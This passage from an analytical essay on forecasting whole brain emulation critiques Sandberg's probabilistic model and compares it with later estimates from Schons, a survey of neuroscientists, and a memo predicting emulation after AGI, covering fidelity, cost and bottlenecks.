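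Sandberg estimates separate dates for scanning and neuroscience. He assumes that serious work on both begins at a random time in the 30 years after 2014, and that scanning then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. He considers the interpretation of scans the hardest part to estimate, so he gives neuroscience a much larger standard deviation of 30 years. In his model, emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready.

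An emulation arrives before 2040 in only 2.4% of the successful scenarios, before 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half and before 2080 in three-quarters. Hardware is the last requirement to be ready in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

The median of 2064 leaves out the 20% of scenarios in which computing never becomes cheap enough. Including them lowers the chance of an emulation by 2064 to 40%, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until some time between 2064 and 2080. These figures are still optimistic, because Sandberg assumes that scanning and neuroscience always succeed eventually. He thinks nobody can estimate the probability that they won't.

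The required level of detail also affects what happens when the first emulation arrives. If a fairly crude model is enough and neuroscience is the last to be ready, computers may already be fast enough to run a great many copies. If hardware comes last, $1 million would buy at most one emulation at first, and society would have more warning because researchers could emulate small animals long before they could afford to emulate a human.

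Sandberg writes in the paper that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which he describes as roughly the proteome level. That is 10³³ instructions per second, but the roadmap puts the proteome level at 10²⁶ operations per second. The mismatch may be just a slip in the text, but if the simulation itself used demands millions of times too high, its hardware dates could be decades too late.

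### Will computing stop getting cheaper?

Earlier versions of the paper used the economist William Nordhaus's data on computing prices, with which hardware never becomes good enough in 51% of scenarios. In the other scenarios, emulation arrives slightly earlier, with a median of 2059, and neuroscience replaces hardware as the most common bottleneck.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to one of these earlier versions, in which Sandberg had fitted an S-shaped curve to the data, so that computing prices fall quickly at first and then approach a floor. Hanson accepted that physical limits exist and that prices may fall more slowly in future, but he did not believe that they would level off within a few decades and stay too high for emulation forever. He argued that if they did, growing a brain in a womb would always be cheaper than running one on manufactured hardware, even though biological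 brains seem far from the best possible design. He also pointed out that Sandberg's budgets never grow, as if the economy had stopped growing.

Hanson's point about budgets matters more for whether emulation ever happens than for when. If budgets grew by 2% a year, they would be 2.7 times as large after 50 years. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the larger budgets would bring the date forward by only about three years. But after 350 years they would be about 1,000 times as large, so a project could afford an emulation in many of the scenarios that Sandberg counts as permanent failures.

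In an appendix to his later version, Sandberg assumes that computing gets cheaper at a constant rate forever. Any finite amount of computing then eventually becomes affordable, as Hanson thought it should. But the median date moves from 2064 to 2115, with quartiles of 2101 and 2129, because a single exponential curve fitted to the whole history of computing follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. Hanson's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the 20% failure rate, but not to expect emulation sooner.

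Changing the shape of one curve moves the median forecast by 51 years, almost twice the distance between the main model's quartiles. The quartiles therefore understate the uncertainty, even if the model treats fidelity correctly.

### Fidelity affects only the hardware

In Sandberg's model, the required level of detail affects the date only by changing how much computing is needed. A scenario that needs every protein gets the same draws for scanning and neuroscience as one that needs only point neurons. Sandberg says the scan must match the resolution of the emulation, but in the forecast, the time needed to develop the scanner doesn't depend on that resolution.

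The model's budget covers only computing, not scanning or proofreading. Wellcome estimated that proofreading alone would cost billions of dollars for a mouse brain. The budget also leaves out electricity, although most of the model's scenarios need far more power than a living brain uses, and some need more than the world currently generates.

Wiring accuracy does not appear in these forecasts, and it would make almost no difference to them if its only effect were on the computing required. Running a complete map takes about 5% more computing than running one that lacks 5% of the synapses. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a project would wait less than two months to get that extra computing for the same money, but finding the missing synapses could take thousands of person-years.

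Extra biological detail increases the computing power an emulation needs. If the requirement rises a hundredfold, a project has to wait for about 6.6 doublings of computing power (log₂ 100), or about 13 years at two years per doubling. It could avoid the wait by running the emulation at a hundredth of normal speed, if it had enough memory. Sandberg mentions slower emulations but doesn't include them in the forecast.

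The model still has value, but forecasters can't use it to find out how much the tolerance for wiring errors matters. Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses, and he recommends several improvements, including a link between progress in scanning and progress in neuroscience.

### What happens when strict requirements slow everything down

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of adding the missing links. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the requirements are loose (point neurons are enough and one synapse in ten can be wrong), a 50% chance that they are moderate, and a 20% chance that they are strict (molecular detail and nearly perfect wiring are needed). Suppose also that each step up multiplies the computing demand by 100, so the hardware is ready in 2040 if the requirements are loose, 2053 if they are moderate, and 2066 if they are strict.

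In version A, as in Sandberg's model, nothing else depends on the requirements. Scanning and proofreading are ready in 2050, and neuroscience in 2055. In version B, scanning and proofreading also take longer under stricter requirements, and are ready in 2045, 2050 or 2080 depending on how strict the requirements are. In version C, neuroscience also takes longer under stricter requirements, and is ready in 2045, 2055 or 2075.

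| Year of the first emulation | Loose (30%) | Moderate (50%) | Strict (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Only computing depends on the requirements | 2055 | 2055 | 2066 | 2057 |
| B. Scanning and proofreading do too | 2055 | 2055 | 2080 | 2060 |
| C. Neuroscience does too | 2045 | 2055 | 2080 | 2057 |

The median is 2055 in every version, and the averages differ by only three years. But the gap between the earliest and latest dates grows from 11 years in version A to 35 in version C. A forecaster who leaves out the links could get the median right but be far too confident in it.

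The links also change what a project gains by learning the true tolerance. Under moderate requirements, the project would expect a date of 2055 in all three versions. If it learns that the requirements are loose, the date stays the same in version A, and also in version B because the project still has to wait for neuroscience, but moves ten years earlier in version C. If it learns that they are strict, the date moves 11 years later in version A and 25 years later in versions B and C.

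Other numbers could move the averages much more, but the spread would usually still widen, because a single fact about the brain would delay several steps at once.

### Overlooked bottlenecks

A forecast can also be wrong because it leaves out a step. Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that emulation depends on a complex network of technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. If one of the omitted technologies develops slowly, it could delay the whole project, however quickly the others advance.

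A forecaster who discovers more prerequisites should usually expect a later date, even if each one looks easy. If each of three prerequisites has an independent 90% chance of being ready by 2070, the chance that all three are ready by then is 73%. With ten such prerequisites, the chance falls to 35%.

Alstott also found that forecasters could identify bottlenecks from noisy predictions. Suppose they expect one technology in 2050 and another in 2080, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Both dates are uncertain, but if the errors are independent, the second technology has a 98% chance of arriving later. Extra money would then do more good if spent on the slower technology.

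Measuring the rules for how synapses change over hours and days could be such a bottleneck, since the memo's author thinks almost nobody is working seriously on it. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and then examining their molecules. It estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs, so uncertainty about the required fidelity affects this step too.

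In Sandberg's model these rules would be part of neuroscience, but the model represents neuroscience with a single random draw, which doesn't show which experiments to start first.

### Hardware is no longer the main worry

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to become affordable long before processing power. For a level 5 emulation on a $1 million budget, they estimated 2019 for memory and 2033 or 2068 for processing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains are memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, not processing power. Sandberg's model includes only processing, so it omits the bottlenecks they identify.

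According to Schons, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors in 2024 to simulate 86 billion simple neurons, as many as in a human brain. The simulation covered about five minutes of simulated time and ran at 1/120 of normal speed, mainly because the links between processors were slow. The researchers had no human connectome, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show a single cell. They also gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. A faster computer would have shortened the run without making the guessed wiring more accurate.

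Estimates of the computing demand are still very uncertain, even for models at the same level of detail. The memo's reference case, taken from the 2025 report's data, gives each neuron five compartments and includes synapses that become temporarily stronger or weaker with use. This model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly 1/700 of the roadmap's figure for level 5, although both models represent the electrical behaviour of neurons. The roadmap allows for many more compartments, about as many as there are synapses. If computing power doubles every two years, it would reach the roadmap's figure 19 years after the memo's.

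### Newer dates

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, could take three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates ten years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for the human.

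An Allen Institute article from May 2026 repeats the range of three to eight years and puts human emulation a few decades away. The article describes the 2025 report that Schons led, so it is not independent support. The project's short summary, from the State of Brain Emulation Report, gives a slightly vaguer forecast that small animals could be emulated within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

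The survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found much later dates. The table compares its medians with the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | Not estimated | Not estimated | 2064 (median) | Level of detail drawn at random |
| Schons | About 2029–2034 (fly or fish) | 2030s | Late 2040s | A generic brain, not a copy of an individual |
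| Survey of neuroscientists | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 | Respondents disagreed about the detail needed |

The median respondent expected emulating the 302-neuron worm to take longer than Schons expects for the 140,000-neuron fly. Schons points out that small brains are not always easier, since a crawling worm bends too much for current software to track all its neurons. That explains why the worm might come after the fly, but not why the dates differ by a decade or more.

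Different ideas of success probably explain some of the gap. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any one animal's memories. The survey was largely about memory, and people who have memories in mind will expect emulation to come later. Attitudes to the field may also differ. Schons spent a year leading a report on how to achieve emulation, while most respondents study the brain for other reasons.

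None of these forecasts includes a maximum error rate for the wiring, yet Schons's costs depend heavily on one. Tens of billions of dollars for 86 billion neurons comes to less than about $1 per neuron. If software did nearly everything but reaching the required accuracy still took one minute of human attention per neuron, the human work would take 1.4 billion hours, or more than 700,000 person-years. At $35 an hour, the low end of what Wellcome's figures imply, it would cost $50 billion. A tolerance that let people skip 90% of the neurons would reduce this to $5 billion.

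### Emulation after artificial general intelligence

The LessWrong memo predicts that emulation will come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. It forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which is before Schons's date for a human emulation. If that is right, forecasts based on today's pace of research aren't very useful, because AI would do much of the remaining work.

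The memo divides that work into three mostly sequential steps. Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change takes 3–12 months, testing the method on mice takes 2–4, and scanning and reconstructing a human brain takes another 2–4. The total is 7–20 months, although the memo's most optimistic figure is about six. Its summary gives a longer timeline than its main text, suggesting that emulation could follow AGI by several years.

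The author says that the AI model Claude helped extensively with the estimates and the writing, so the figures need checking. Most of the arithmetic holds up, but several statements do not match their sources:

- The memo describes 20 electron microscopes that "took roughly four years" to scan a mouse brain. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at that resolution, and the figure can only be a projection. Wellcome's projection, as Schons reports it, was 20 microscopes for about five years.
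- It gives the mid-2040s as the earliest expert date for a human emulation, while the estimate it quotes from Schons is the late 2040s.
- It suggests that Schons has in mind a model whose synapses never change. His essay lists changes in wiring due to activity among the things that any viable emulation must include.

A more important weakness is the assumed speed of the human scan. The memo estimates that 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. This figure combines the tissue preparation of one method with the speed of a microscope whose resolution is still too low to trace neurons. At the speed researchers have achieved with adequate resolution, the same scan would take about 900,000 microscopes.

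The order of events in the memo depends much less on these details than on when AGI arrives. If AGI took until 2060, Schons's emulation could come first, and the memo's estimate of 7–20 months would no longer matter. If the required fidelity is stricter than the author supposes, the mouse tests could fail many times before anyone is ready to scan a person.

### What AI can speed up

AI can already do much of the tracing and proofreading, and both Schons and the memo's author expect it to take over nearly all of this work. It could also help researchers design experiments, fit models to recordings and write faster simulation software. Computers can do all of these tasks once the data exist.

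Getting the data takes physical work. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature before use. Fixing, expanding and staining a brain takes at least several weeks, according to the memo. More microscopes can shorten the imaging, but someone has to build them and supply the parts. Schons doubts that faster AI will speed up the whole process to the same extent, because its dozens of steps depend on one another.

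Suppose a project needs ten years of analysis followed by five years of laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis 100 times faster, the total falls from 15 years to 5.1, so the project is only about three times as fast. Laboratory work takes up nearly all of those 5.1 years, so doubling it to meet strict fidelity requirements would raise the total to 10.1 years.

AI therefore makes some kinds of fidelity much cheaper than others. If an emulation needs more accurate wiring, most of the extra work is proofreading, which software may soon do at little cost, except where tissue is damaged or missing. If the emulation needs more molecular markers, technicians have to stain and image the tissue again for each new set.

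Tests of learning and memory are slow for a similar reason. To find out whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze after six months as well as a real mouse does, researchers have to wait six months for the real mouse, even though a fast computer might run the emulation through the same period in a few weeks.
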